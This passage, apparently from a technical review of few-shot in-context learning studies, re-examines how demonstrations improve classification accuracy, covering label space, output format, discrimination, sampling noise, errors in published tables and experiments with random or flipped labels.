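Telling out-of-space answers from out-of-format ones takes a further judgement, because the script finds no label in either. Some of the published examples could have been classified the other way. One reply to a paraphrase question was that the two sentences "describe similar events, but they are not exactly the same". Long and colleagues call this out-of-space, but it could easily mean "non-equivalent", which would make it out-of-format. They also class "Neutral" as out-of-space in a hate-speech task, where many people would take it to mean "non-hate". These decisions move points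 between label space and output format without affecting discrimination, so the sum of those two terms is more reliable than either one.

### Changes that come from sampling

Long and colleagues ran the models at the default temperature of 1, where the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so some answers would change even if the demonstrations had no effect.

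Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering a text correctly, and it sees exactly the same prompt twice. The answer goes from wrong to right with probability $(1-p)p$ and from right to wrong with probability $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 0.8 for every text, 16 per cent of the answers improve and 16 per cent get worse on average. The discrimination term subtracts one from the other, so its expected value is zero, as it should be. But with 1,000 texts its standard deviation is still

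$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. With the 71 texts of WNLI it is 6.7 points.

The study averaged its results over five random draws of demonstrations, which reduces the noise. But if all five comparisons used the same zero-shot answers, the noise in those answers would remain, and the standard deviation for 1,000 texts would fall only to 1.4 points. It would fall to 0.8 if each comparison had its own zero-shot run. The four models' average discrimination scores all lie between −1.8 and 0.9 points. These averages cover up to nine datasets, so they are more precise than any single score, but many of the differences between individual datasets could be noise.

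Sampling may also explain some of the answers that got worse. Long and colleagues found a surprisingly large share of right-to-wrong changes and suggested that demonstrations can confuse a model. On Medical Question Pairs, among the texts that ChatGPT answered validly both with and without demonstrations, 31.2 per cent went from wrong to right and 17.0 per cent from right to wrong. On the film reviews of SST-2, the figures were 1.8 and 1.0 per cent. If being right in one run were unrelated to being right in the other, the medical figures would be 31.0 and 16.8 per cent, almost exactly those observed. Frequent guessing in both runs could produce this pattern, as could a model that gave nearly every pair the same label without demonstrations and stopped doing so with them. Only a repeat of the zero-shot run could show how much of the change is due to chance.

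### Checking the published sums

Because the identity is exact, it can be used to check the published figures. Long and colleagues report the three terms in one appendix table and the gain in accuracy in another, for 34 combinations of model and dataset. They dropped Llama 2 from the two hate-speech datasets because its safety training kept it from answering meaningfully. The table below adds up the terms for some of these combinations, in percentage points.

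| Model and dataset | Label space | Output format | Discrimination | Sum | Printed gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, RTE | 8.81 | 11.12 | 0.65 | 20.58 | 20.58 |
| ChatGPT, AG News | 10.14 | 9.16 | −2.98 | 16.32 | 16.46 |
| GPT-3, WNLI | 3.66 | 4.23 | 6.20 | 14.09 | 22.54 |
| Llama 2, MRPC | 2.21 | 1.47 | 3.58 | 7.26 | 15.74 |
| ChatGPT, Medical Question Pairs | 14.23 | 5.44 | 9.51 | 29.18 | 42.07 |
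| ChatGPT, MRPC | 5.44 | 3.68 | 9.51 | 18.63 | 36.32 |

Rounding can account for a gap of at most 0.02 points between the printed gain and the sum of its terms. Only Llama 2 on RTE has a gap that small, though 20 of the 34 combinations of model and dataset are within one point. Five have gaps of more than five points. The two largest are for ChatGPT on the paraphrase datasets, where the terms add up to 12.9 and 17.7 points less than the printed gain.

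Noise in the answers can't explain why the printed gains differ from the sums of the terms if all the figures come from the same answers. Separate runs for the accuracies and the terms could cause random differences, but the gain should then be larger than the sum in some cases and smaller in others. In all 14 cases where the gap exceeds one point, the gain is larger. The script that measured accuracy may have rejected some zero-shot answers that the sorting counted as valid and correct, but this is only a guess, and a copying error is also possible.

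The tables contain some errors. One version of the paper prints the discrimination scores twice, the second time under a caption about newly valid answers. The other version has different numbers under that caption. For Llama 2, one table gives an average gain of 13.2 points and another gives 17.0. The lower figure is wrong because it divides the total for seven datasets by nine. Llama 2's average terms sum to 13.7, which is close to the incorrect gain but more than three points below the correct one.

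How much discrimination contributes for ChatGPT depends on which of its figures are wrong. On MRPC, its share of valid answers rose by only 11.8 points. If hardly any valid answers were lost, as Long and colleagues report in general, newly valid answers can explain only about 12 of the 36.3 points of improvement. The remaining 24 or 25 points would have to come from discrimination, for which the paper prints 9.5. The same reasoning gives roughly 18 points on Medical Question Pairs. Assigning all the missing points on these two datasets to discrimination would raise ChatGPT's average discrimination term from 0.9 to 4.3 points, about half the size of its label-space term and too large to look marginal.

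The accuracy gains may instead be wrong. The printed discrimination scores fit the separate table of wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes if about two-thirds of the medical answers and three-quarters of the MRPC answers were valid both times, which is plausible. That agreement is weak evidence, because both tables probably come from the same count. The two scores are both 9.51, which could be a coincidence, since 290 out of 3,050 answers and 194 out of 2,040 both round to it. The tables do not show whether the scores or the gains are wrong.

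### What a cleaner measurement would need

The simplest improvement is a second zero-shot run with the same prompt. Applying the same formulas to its answers, as if they came from a prompt with demonstrations, shows how far the three terms differ from zero by chance. One repeat gives only a rough estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 221 of 4,116 results, or 5.4 per cent, changed between two runs. It cautions that this is a single estimate and that a temporary problem with the service during one run would look the same as ordinary randomness.

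Lowering the temperature helps but may not be enough. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models as judges of other models' answers and found that 14 per cent of pairwise verdicts changed on a second run. Temperature 0 reduced these changes by 43 to 79 per cent. Averaging several answers to each text is more reliable. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured the noise from generating answers separately from the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models were compared on the same questions, the noise from generating answers was typically larger, so averaging repeated answers made much smaller differences detectable. The paper covered many models on tests with right and wrong answers, and the same approach should suit a comparison of two prompts.

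To measure discrimination on all the texts, researchers could also restrict the replies to the permitted labels, both with and without demonstrations. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the accuracies without and with demonstrations when the model writes freely, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the accuracies when it can only give a permitted label. Then

$$a_1 - a_0 = (c_1 - c_0) + \big[(c_0 - a_0) - (c_1 - a_1)\big].$$

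The first part is the improvement in choosing among valid labels, and the part in square brackets is the reduction in accuracy lost to free writing. In the example with 100 texts, suppose that the restricted accuracies are 67 per cent without demonstrations and 74 per cent with them. Discrimination then contributes 7 points, and label space and output format together contribute 15, where the counting method gave 1 and 21. Dividing the 15 points between label space and output format would still require reading the invalid answers. The restriction can also change the model's answers, especially if the model would otherwise explain its reasoning first. The option-letter tests in *My Answer is C* showed that the label a model ranks highest is not always the one it writes.

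Demonstrations also lengthen the prompt, which might affect accuracy whatever they contain. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, which classified 58.3 per cent of texts correctly without demonstrations and 55.9 per cent with them. The researchers then kept the demonstrations in the prompt but blocked the final token from attending to them, so the model could not use them directly when choosing its answer. Accuracy rose to 59.3 per cent. They conclude that the content of the demonstrations hurt this model while the extra length helped. The one-point benefit from length is too small to rely on, since the result comes from a single compressed model and some information from the demonstrations could still have reached the final token through the words of the text being classified. Padding the prompt with unrelated text of the same length would be a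 simpler control, and it would work for models available only through a company's servers.

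## The view that examples mainly regulate the wording of answers

Long and colleagues argue that a language model can judge most texts about as well without demonstrations as with them, and that demonstrations mainly get it to answer with a permitted label in a readable format. Min and colleagues also think that examples specify a task rather than teach it, but they did not examine written replies. Long and colleagues' evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models from 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Instruct (which they call GPT-3), Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. Current models are far more capable, so the results are best treated as historical.

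The baseline zero-shot prompts were very short. For hate speech, the whole instruction was "Please perform Hate Speech Detection task", which names the task but not the labels. This left a lot of information for the demonstrations to supply.

With demonstrations, the average share of valid answers rose from 76–81 per cent, depending on the model, to 95–98 per cent. Average accuracy rose by 9 points for Mistral, 14 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 17 for Llama 2 and 19 for ChatGPT. Three of the models did best with five demonstrations and got worse with more. GPT-3.5 Instruct did best with 15, the largest number tested.

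The table divides the gains among the three contributions, using one dataset for each type of task. Each cell gives the gains in accuracy points from label space, output format and discrimination, in that order.

| Dataset | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 Instruct | Mistral | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.2 / 1.6 / 0.7 | 3.2 / 1.3 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.5 / 1.1 | 6.2 / 0.9 / −2.7 |
| RTE (entailment) | 13.3 / 9.7 / 6.9 | 8.1 / 7.2 / 6.1 | 9.5 / 3.5 / −1.5 | 8.8 / 11.1 / 0.7 |
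| Medical Question Pairs (paraphrase) | 14.2 / 5.4 / 9.5 | 2.0 / 8.7 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.9 / 1.5 / 3.6 |
| Hate Speech 18 (hate speech) | 2.5 / 8.2 / −16.6 | 3.5 / 2.8 / −8.6 | −0.1 / 0.1 / −6.8 | not tested |
| TREC (question type) | 21.3 / 1.6 / −2.3 | 19.8 / 1.9 / −3.1 | 57.0 / 0.8 / 1.8 | 35.5 / 1.0 / −7.8 |
| **Average of all datasets** | 8.8 / 5.3 / 0.91 | 6.3 / 5.5 / 0.42 | 8.7 / 1.6 / −1.82 | 10.8 / 2.8 / 0.12 |

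On average, label space contributes 6 to 11 points, output format contributes 2 to 5, and discrimination contributes almost nothing. These averages clearly support the view, but the datasets differ too much for one description to fit them all.

### Differences between tasks

On SST-2, ChatGPT had little to gain from demonstrations. Without them, it already gave a valid answer to 95 per cent of the film reviews and classified 90.5 per cent correctly. Mistral had more room to improve, because 22 per cent of its zero-shot replies were invalid, but demonstrations only reduced this to 19 per cent. Mistral was right about 98 per cent of the reviews it answered validly, so invalid replies caused nearly all of its errors. If demonstrations mainly regulate the wording of answers, they should have worked well here.

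Discrimination contributed most on the entailment and paraphrase tasks, at least for ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct. ChatGPT gained 6.9 points from it on RTE and 9.5 on each of the two paraphrase datasets. The true figure for the paraphrase datasets may be larger, because the published terms add up to much less than the total gain. Examples may help on these tasks because "equivalent" is a matter of degree, and they can show how close two sentences have to be. This doesn't explain why Mistral lost 6.0 points of discrimination on the news sentences of MRPC.

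Hate Speech 18 shows the opposite pattern. ChatGPT's share of valid answers rose from 85 to almost 100 per cent, yet its accuracy fell from 71.9 to 68.1 per cent. Among the posts it answered validly both times, 20.0 per cent went from right to wrong and only 2.8 per cent from wrong to right. The published figures do not separate the two classes, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT started to call too many posts hateful or too few.

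The models were probably not learning a bad rule from the labels on these posts. When Long and colleagues replaced every label with a wrong one, discrimination fell by less than it had with correct labels, by 15.6 points for ChatGPT, 3.8 for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 4.3 for Mistral. The problem also seems specific to this dataset, since the change in discrimination on hateful tweets ranged only from −1.3 to 3.1 points.

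TREC, whose six classes are hard to guess, has the largest label-space gains. Only 9.4 per cent of Mistral's zero-shot answers were valid, and 6.0 per cent were correct. Demonstrations raised these figures to 86.0 and 65.1 per cent. On AG News, whose four classes are easier to guess, the label-space gains were 3 to 11 points, and all four models lost 2 to 3 points of discrimination.

Long and colleagues slightly overstate the losses when they write that discrimination became negative for all models on hate detection and multi-class tasks. In their figures, GPT-3.5 Instruct gained 3.1 points on the tweets and Mistral gained 1.8 on TREC.

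### How much depends on one dataset

ChatGPT's discrimination scores average 0.91 points over nine datasets, but this includes an extreme value of −16.58 for Hate Speech 18. Without that dataset, the average is 3.1. Leaving it out also raises the average for GPT-3.5 Instruct from 0.4 to 1.5 and for Mistral from −1.8 to −1.2.

The label-space averages depend on TREC in a similar way. Without it, Mistral's falls from 8.7 to 2.6 points and Llama 2's from 10.8 to 6.7. Label space still contributes more than discrimination for every model, whichever dataset is dropped, but the full averages make the difference look much larger than it is. For Mistral, the evidence that demonstrations bring large benefits of any kind comes mostly from TREC, a question-classification task whose labels the model could not have predicted without them.

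### Right answers that became wrong

Long and colleagues found that discrimination scores were near zero because demonstrations changed many valid answers, some for better and some for worse, not because they changed few. The table gives the average percentage of answers that changed in each direction, among texts with valid answers both with and without demonstrations. The last two columns are in points of accuracy.

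| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Discrimination as published | Discrimination recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.1 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 10.3 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral | 7.3 | 6.9 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The recalculated column starts from the shares for each dataset. Demonstrations made very few valid answers invalid, so one can multiply the difference between the two shares by the proportion of answers that were valid without demonstrations. For ChatGPT on WNLI, 15.09 per cent of answers improved and 3.86 per cent got worse, and 80.28 per cent of the zero-shot answers were valid:

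$$(0.1509 - 0.0386) \times 0.8028 \approx 0.090.$$

The recalculated score is 9.0 points, compared with the published 4.8. With 9.0, the three contributions add up exactly to the published gain in accuracy. Across the 34 combinations of model and dataset, the sum is within one point of the published gain in 27 with the recalculated scores and in 20 with the published ones. The seven exceptions after recalculation are all on WNLI or the paraphrase datasets. The recalculation also changes Llama 2's result on SST-2 from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.9.

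The published discrimination scores are therefore probably a little too low in general. The correction doesn't overturn the main finding, because 2 points is still far less than ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 Instruct gained from label space.

Llama 2's recalculated average is positive even though more of its answers got worse than improved. On TREC, 30.5 per cent of its answers went from right to wrong, but that percentage is calculated from only about a third of the questions, because the rest had no valid zero-shot answer. TREC therefore counts for less when the percentages are converted into points of accuracy.

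Some of the changes in both directions must come from sampling. Long and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen examples may also cause changes by being irrelevant or misleading for a particular text. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) provides some support for this. It altered the texts in the demonstrations while keeping them correct for the task, and found that this could substantially reduce performance on sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems. The harm was greatest for smaller models, harder tasks and larger proportions of altered examples.

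The study attributes the harm to a mismatch between the kind of text in the examples and the kind in the question. Examples from the same dataset as the question should usually match it better than deliberately altered ones. The result shows that correct examples can mislead a model, but it does not show that they caused most of the right-to-wrong changes in the earlier study.

### Demonstrations with wrong labels

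If demonstrations mainly regulate the wording of answers, a wrong label should work almost as well as a correct one, because it shows the same classes in the same wording. Long and colleagues tested this by giving every demonstration an incorrect label and measuring how many answers became valid and how much accuracy changed.

When the examples had wrong labels, the share of newly valid answers fell only from 18.7 to 18.3 per cent for ChatGPT, from 15.4 to 14.2 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, from 13.8 to 11.2 for Mistral and from 20.4 to 20.1 for Llama 2. The average gain in accuracy fell by 1.2 points for ChatGPT, 1.6 for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 5.0 for Mistral and 3.9 for Llama 2. Long and colleagues conclude that examples with wrong labels still regulate label space and format, and that the wrong labels damage only discrimination, which contributes little to begin with.

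Proponents of this view use it to explain why incorrect labels did so little harm in the experiments of Min and colleagues. It can't explain those results, because the experiments used candidate scoring, under which every answer is valid. Any benefit that remained with incorrect labels must have come from better choices among the permitted answers.

The conclusion holds up fairly well on the datasets with two classes, where a wrong label is always the opposite label. Switching from correct to flipped labels left ChatGPT's average accuracy on these datasets unchanged and lowered that of GPT-3.5 Instruct by 0.5 points, Llama 2 by 2.0 and Mistral by 4.2. A model that had learned the flipped pairing of texts and labels from its five examples would have reversed most of its answers. The main exception is GPT-3.5 Instruct on SST-2, where flipping the labels turned a gain of 5.6 points into a loss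 of 5.0, almost entirely by worsening discrimination.

TREC is different, and the next table shows how much demonstrations raised accuracy there, first with correct labels and then with wrong ones. The last two columns divide the reduction in that gain between questions that already had valid answers and questions whose answers became valid with demonstrations. This division is possible because the two groups' contributions must add up to the total gain.

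| Model | Gain, correct labels | Gain, wrong labels | Change in discrimination | Change among newly valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21.4 | 12.1 | −4.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 20.6 | 11.0 | −1.8 | −7.8 |
| Mistral | 59.1 | 46.6 | −1.5 | −11.0 |
| Llama 2 | 29.0 | 13.6 | −2.7 | −12.7 |

Wrong labels lower Mistral's score by 12.5 points and Llama 2's by 15.4, and discrimination accounts for less than a fifth of the drop for each model. Most of the drop occurs among the newly valid answers, whose benefit the accounting assigns to label space and output format. Output format contributed at most 1 point for these two models even with correct labels, so the label-space term must have shrunk a great deal. The published terms for both models match the total gains on TREC to within about half a point, so errors in the tables are unlikely to explain losses this large.

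Long and colleagues missed this because they measured label space in two ways. They defined the label-space term to count only answers that become both valid and right, but in the wrong-label experiment they used the share of answers that became valid, whether right or wrong. For Llama 2 on TREC, that share fell only from 60.4 to 58.3 per cent, but the proportion of those answers that were right fell from about 61 to 41 per cent. For Mistral, the proportion that were right fell from about 75 to 64 per cent. GPT-3.5 Instruct is a partial exception, since most of its loss came from fewer answers becoming valid.

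The names of the TREC classes may explain why correct labels matter so much there. "Entity" and "description and abstract concept" are vague, so a model has to learn from the examples which questions belong to each class. Most people would call this discrimination, even though the method counts it as label space. AG News has clearer class names, such as "sports" and "business", and wrong labels lowered accuracy there by only 1 to 3 points.

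### Tasks with longer answers

Long and colleagues also tested named entity recognition, where a model finds the names in a sentence and gives each one a type, such as person or location. Output format contributed less there than label space or discrimination, which they attribute to instructions that already hinted at the answer's layout. The division among the three factors is rougher than in classification. A model may pick out different names with and without demonstrations, so the researchers could only compare the total numbers of each kind of error.

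Their experiments on summaries give better evidence that models copy the wording of examples. For SamSum, a collection of chat conversations, adding examples raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's score for overlap with human summaries from 26.4 to 32.3. When the researchers rewrote the summaries in the examples more formally, keeping the same meaning, the score fell to 27.6, which removed most of the gain. The effect was smaller for summaries of Reddit posts, where examples raised the score from 14.7 to 19.6 and rewriting them lowered it to 18.0.

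### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full three-way count on newer models, but several studies test parts of the argument. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with instructions that listed the labels. One minimal prompt was a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

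When the models wrote freely, their accuracy with minimal prompts was often no better than chance. Adding two examples per class raised accuracy significantly, but not to the level reached with prompts that listed the labels. After a minimal prompt, the permitted labels had probabilities between about $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-31}$. Examples usually raised these probabilities a lot, but made no significant difference where the instruction already named the labels. These results fit the view that examples mainly supply missing information about the answer.

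Pecher and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each layer of the models to predict the correct label from the layer's internal activations (the numbers it computes while the model reads the prompt). On SST-2 and AG News, the classifiers for the middle and later layers did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with examples. The models therefore seem to represent the distinction between the classes even when their answers don't reflect it, although a trained classifier can also pick up patterns that the model itself would never use. On a harder dataset with seven emotions, prompts that listed the labels improved the classifiers' accuracy too, so a better prompt may change more than the wording of the answer.

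Dwivedi and Soni found that Llama 3.1 8B scored a macro-F1 of 0.53 on AG News with no examples and 0.86 with one. They conclude that the model could already classify the stories but needed to be shown how to answer. But they do not report how many of this model's replies were unreadable, and they cut every reply off after 20 tokens. With eight examples, the score fell back to 0.55, which is odd if examples teach the format, because eight show it more clearly than one.

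Other results show that examples can change which label a model chooses even when format is unlikely to be the problem. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) asked models to recognise light-verb constructions, phrases like "take a walk" in which the noun carries most of the meaning. The prompt restricted the answer to 1 or 0. Without examples, the models tended to answer 0 every time. Examples largely removed this bias, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 14B then reached 84 to 86 per cent accuracy.

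Llama 3.1 8B scored only 67 per cent, the same as a model that always answers 0, because two of the three equally large groups of test items were negative. The examples still changed its behaviour considerably. It recognised 88 per cent of the light-verb constructions but now also labelled many other phrases as positive.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that the label on a single example can also matter. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 did best on three entailment datasets when the one example in the prompt was a case of entailment, but Mistral did not follow this pattern. Any single example shows the same layout and the same kind of short answer, so output format alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

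Later results on hate speech are as mixed as the original ones. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found no prompt with examples that matched its zero-shot prompt, while *From BERT to Qwen* (2025) reports that examples substantially improved on zero-shot prompting for small Qwen and Gemma models. Neither study separates invalid replies from misjudged posts, so the disagreement could come from the quality of the zero-shot prompts as much as from the examples.

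The strongest evidence against this view from a newer model comes from Krishna Kumar, who excluded unreadable answers from the scores. With eight correctly labelled examples, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over eight classification tasks rose from 69.5 to 79.3 per cent. This gain could not come directly from making answers readable, although the scored texts may have differed somewhat between the two conditions. With flipped labels, average accuracy fell to 52.8 per cent. If the model had learned only the permitted labels and their wording from the examples, flipping the labels should have made little difference.

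## The view that models learn from the pairing of texts and labels

Several groups of researchers argue that models learn from which text has which label, which would make Krishna Kumar's result with flipped labels easier to explain. They say the early experiments mostly missed this because they averaged over very different datasets and used small models, short prompts and insensitive measures. The evidence for this view is good, but the best-known measurements exaggerate the effect, because changing the labels in a prompt often also changes how many times each label appears.

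### A slope and a ratio

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated Min and colleagues' random-label experiment on 17 classification datasets. They worked mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, used 16 demonstrations and the direct form of candidate scoring, and measured performance by plain accuracy. They also introduced two measures of how much correct labels matter.

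The first, *label-correctness sensitivity*, is the slope of a straight line. If $s$ is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels and $y$ is accuracy, the line is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

and $\beta_1$ is the sensitivity. On the question types of TREC, GPT-NeoX scored 34.8, 41.2, 43.9, 56.8 and 67.4 per cent when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the labels were correct. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.32, so each extra percentage point of correct labels adds about a third of a point of accuracy. The average over all 17 datasets was 0.31.

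The second measure is the *ground-truth label effect ratio*, which divides the gap between gold and random labels by the gap between gold labels and no demonstrations:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

For GPT-NeoX on TREC, this is

$$\frac{67.44 - 42.60}{67.44 - 21.20} = \frac{24.84}{46.24} \approx 0.54.$$

Correct labels therefore account for 54 per cent of the gain from demonstrations, and random labels keep the other 46 per cent. Min and colleagues reported the share that random labels keep, which is one minus this ratio, so the two groups disagree about the size of the same quantity.

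The next table shows how much the results vary. The slopes and ratios are calculated from the accuracies that Yoo and colleagues report. "Shuffled" means that they randomly reassigned the gold labels among the texts in the same prompt.

| Model and dataset | None | Gold | Random | Shuffled | Slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, SST-2 | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
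| GPT-J, SST-2 | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 0.38 | 2.48 |
| GPT-NeoX, TREC | 21.2 | 67.4 | 42.6 | 36.2 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| GPT-NeoX, financial news | 21.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 57.6 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-NeoX, Medical Question Pairs | 49.5 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| GPT-NeoX, Hate Speech 18 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 89.5 | 0.75 | −3.06 |

An average of such results is a poor guide to any one dataset. The slope for GPT-NeoX on WNLI, for example, is −0.09. Yoo and colleagues found that slopes below 0.1 occur mostly where the model can hardly do the task. This supports the suspicion that near-chance results made random labels look harmless in the earlier study.

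The ratio is less reliable than the slope. Yoo and colleagues clip it to between 0 and 1. On Hate Speech 18, gold-labelled demonstrations did worse than none, so the ratio is 0 even though random labels lowered accuracy by nearly 14 points. On the medical questions, the ratio of 0.34 represents about a third of a gain of only 2.4 points.

### Pairing and label frequency

The most striking result in the study by Yoo and colleagues is on Hate Speech 18. They put the difference between all-correct and all-wrong labels at up to 80 points for GPT-J, but their appendix gives accuracies of 80.5 and 14.0 per cent, a difference of 67 points. This difference has a simpler explanation than learning from the pairing, although it looks like strong evidence for such learning.

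About 89.5 per cent of the posts belong to one class. Without demonstrations, both models got exactly the score they would have got by always giving that label. Replacing every label with a wrong one removes almost every instance of the common label from the prompt, so a model that just repeats the most frequent label in the prompt would see its score fall from about 90 per cent to about 10.

Shuffling the labels breaks their pairing with the texts but keeps the number of times each label appears. GPT-NeoX scored 89.5 per cent on Hate Speech 18 with shuffled labels and 85.0 per cent with gold labels. The collapse with wrong labels therefore seems to come mainly from label frequency.

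The same problem affects the averages. Random labels lowered GPT-NeoX's average score by 15.7 points across the 17 datasets, while shuffled labels lowered it by 7.2. For GPT-J, the drops were 18.7 and 5.5 points across 16 datasets, excluding one whose printed figures duplicate another's. More than half of the apparent effect of correct labels therefore disappears when the label frequencies stay the same. However, shuffling probably understates the effect, because it leaves many labels correct when one class dominates. If there are two classes and one contains 90 per cent of the texts, about 82 per cent of the shuffled labels will still be correct.

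To address this problem, Yoo and colleagues reran the unbalanced hate-speech datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J. Shuffling also lowered scores sharply on some datasets, by 31 and 19 points for the two models on TREC and by 23 and 26 points on the financial news sentences. Both datasets have labels that are hard to guess, so one would expect the pairing to matter there.

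Yoo and colleagues also found that the slope rose with the number of examples and was lower with more detailed task descriptions and with the channel method. Some of the disagreement arises because Min and colleagues used the channel method for many of their classification results and averaged macro-F1, which gives less weight than accuracy to the most common class.

### The reply about random labels

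In the published version of their paper, Min and colleagues accept that flipped labels substantially lower classification performance. They object that the first version of the rebuttal estimated performance with random labels by interpolating between the results with correct and flipped labels, rather than measuring it.

The objection is reasonable, because a steep fall in accuracy with flipped labels doesn't show that random labels do much harm. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent with gold labels and 50 per cent with flipped ones. Interpolation gives 70 per cent for random labels, but the model could easily score 85 per cent with them, because random labels don't point to the opposite rule as flipped labels do.

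The later version of the rebuttal samples random labels directly, so its figures can be used to check the interpolation. On the nine two-class datasets, the midpoint between all-wrong and all-correct accuracy is on average within one point of the measured random-label accuracy, for both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Errors on single datasets are as large as 19 points but have no consistent direction. Interpolation therefore doesn't explain why the two groups reached different conclusions.

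### Task recognition and task learning

With gold labels, a model can learn from the pairing, but it can also just recognise a familiar task from words like "positive" and "negative". Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure these abilities separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

They define *task recognition* as identifying the task from the texts and labels without using the pairing, then applying what the model learned in training. If a model does only this, its prediction stays the same when it gets the texts and the labels as two separate collections:

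$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{k}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{k}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{k}).$$

*Task learning* means acquiring a new mapping from the pairs of texts and labels. A model can rely only on recognition when the labels are assigned at random, and only on learning when they are arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, provided that nothing else in the prompt identifies the task. Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every test text because even digits are not neutral; they found, for instance, that "0" is biased towards "negative".

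The experiment covered 16 classification datasets and three families of base models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The prompts contained 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

| Labels | What the score reflects | With a larger model | With more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | recognition and learning | rises | rises |
| Random | recognition | hardly changes | hardly changes |
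| Arbitrary | learning | rises steeply | rises in large models, hardly changes in small ones |

Even the smallest models could recognise tasks. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above guessing and the smallest OPT model about 5. Gold labels were hardly better than random ones at that size, as Min and colleagues had found, but the gap between gold and random labels widened as the models and prompts grew. With 32 examples, the largest models scored well above their random-label results when the labels were arbitrary. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples with arbitrary labels to match their gold-label accuracy, though LLaMA-65B did not match its own. The improvement was much clearer for sentiment than for entailment.

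Success with arbitrary labels shows that a model uses the pairing, but the model may not have had much to learn. If it can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, it only has to work out which label stands for which class. With $C$ classes there are $C!$ possible assignments, so this takes $\log_2(C!)$ bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 9.5 bits for six. In principle, a single clear example is enough for two classes. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from training, which one could call an advanced form of task recognition.

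The comparison could also understate how well the models learn from pairings, because the prompts with gold and random labels included phrases such as "The sentiment is", while the prompts with arbitrary labels had only neutral wording. The models might have done better with arbitrary labels if those prompts had included similar phrases.

The distinction between recognition and learning partly matches Long and colleagues' division into label space, output format and discrimination. The first two resemble recognition, because randomly labelled examples can convey both. The flat random-label curves fit this too, since a few examples are enough to show which labels exist. Discrimination resembles learning, because it concerns which text gets which label.

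But the categories don't match exactly. Pan and colleagues restricted the answers to the permitted labels, so in their experiment recognition can only show up as better choices among valid answers. For instance, randomly labelled examples might show a base model without instructions that the task is about hate speech, and so improve its choices between "hate" and "non-hate". This improvement would count as recognition for Pan and colleagues, but as discrimination in the three-way count.

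The reverse happens on TREC, where the label-space share of the three-way count includes gains that depended partly on correct labels. The scores for recognition and learning also don't add up to the gold-label score, and Pan and colleagues compare them with guessing rather than with a prompt without demonstrations. Their results therefore can't be converted into the three contributions.

### Effects that accuracy hides

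Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argue that accuracy is too coarse to show whether a model uses the pairing. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.95 after gold-labelled examples and 0.60 after randomly labelled ones, both predictions count as correct, even though the model's confidence has dropped.

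The average log likelihood picks up this change. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over the test texts. The cost of random labels is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\ln p_{\text{gold}}(y_i) - \ln p_{\text{random}}(y_i)\right].$$

In the example, the text contributes $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.60 \approx 0.46$. Kossen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the labels and low when it puts most of its probability on one.

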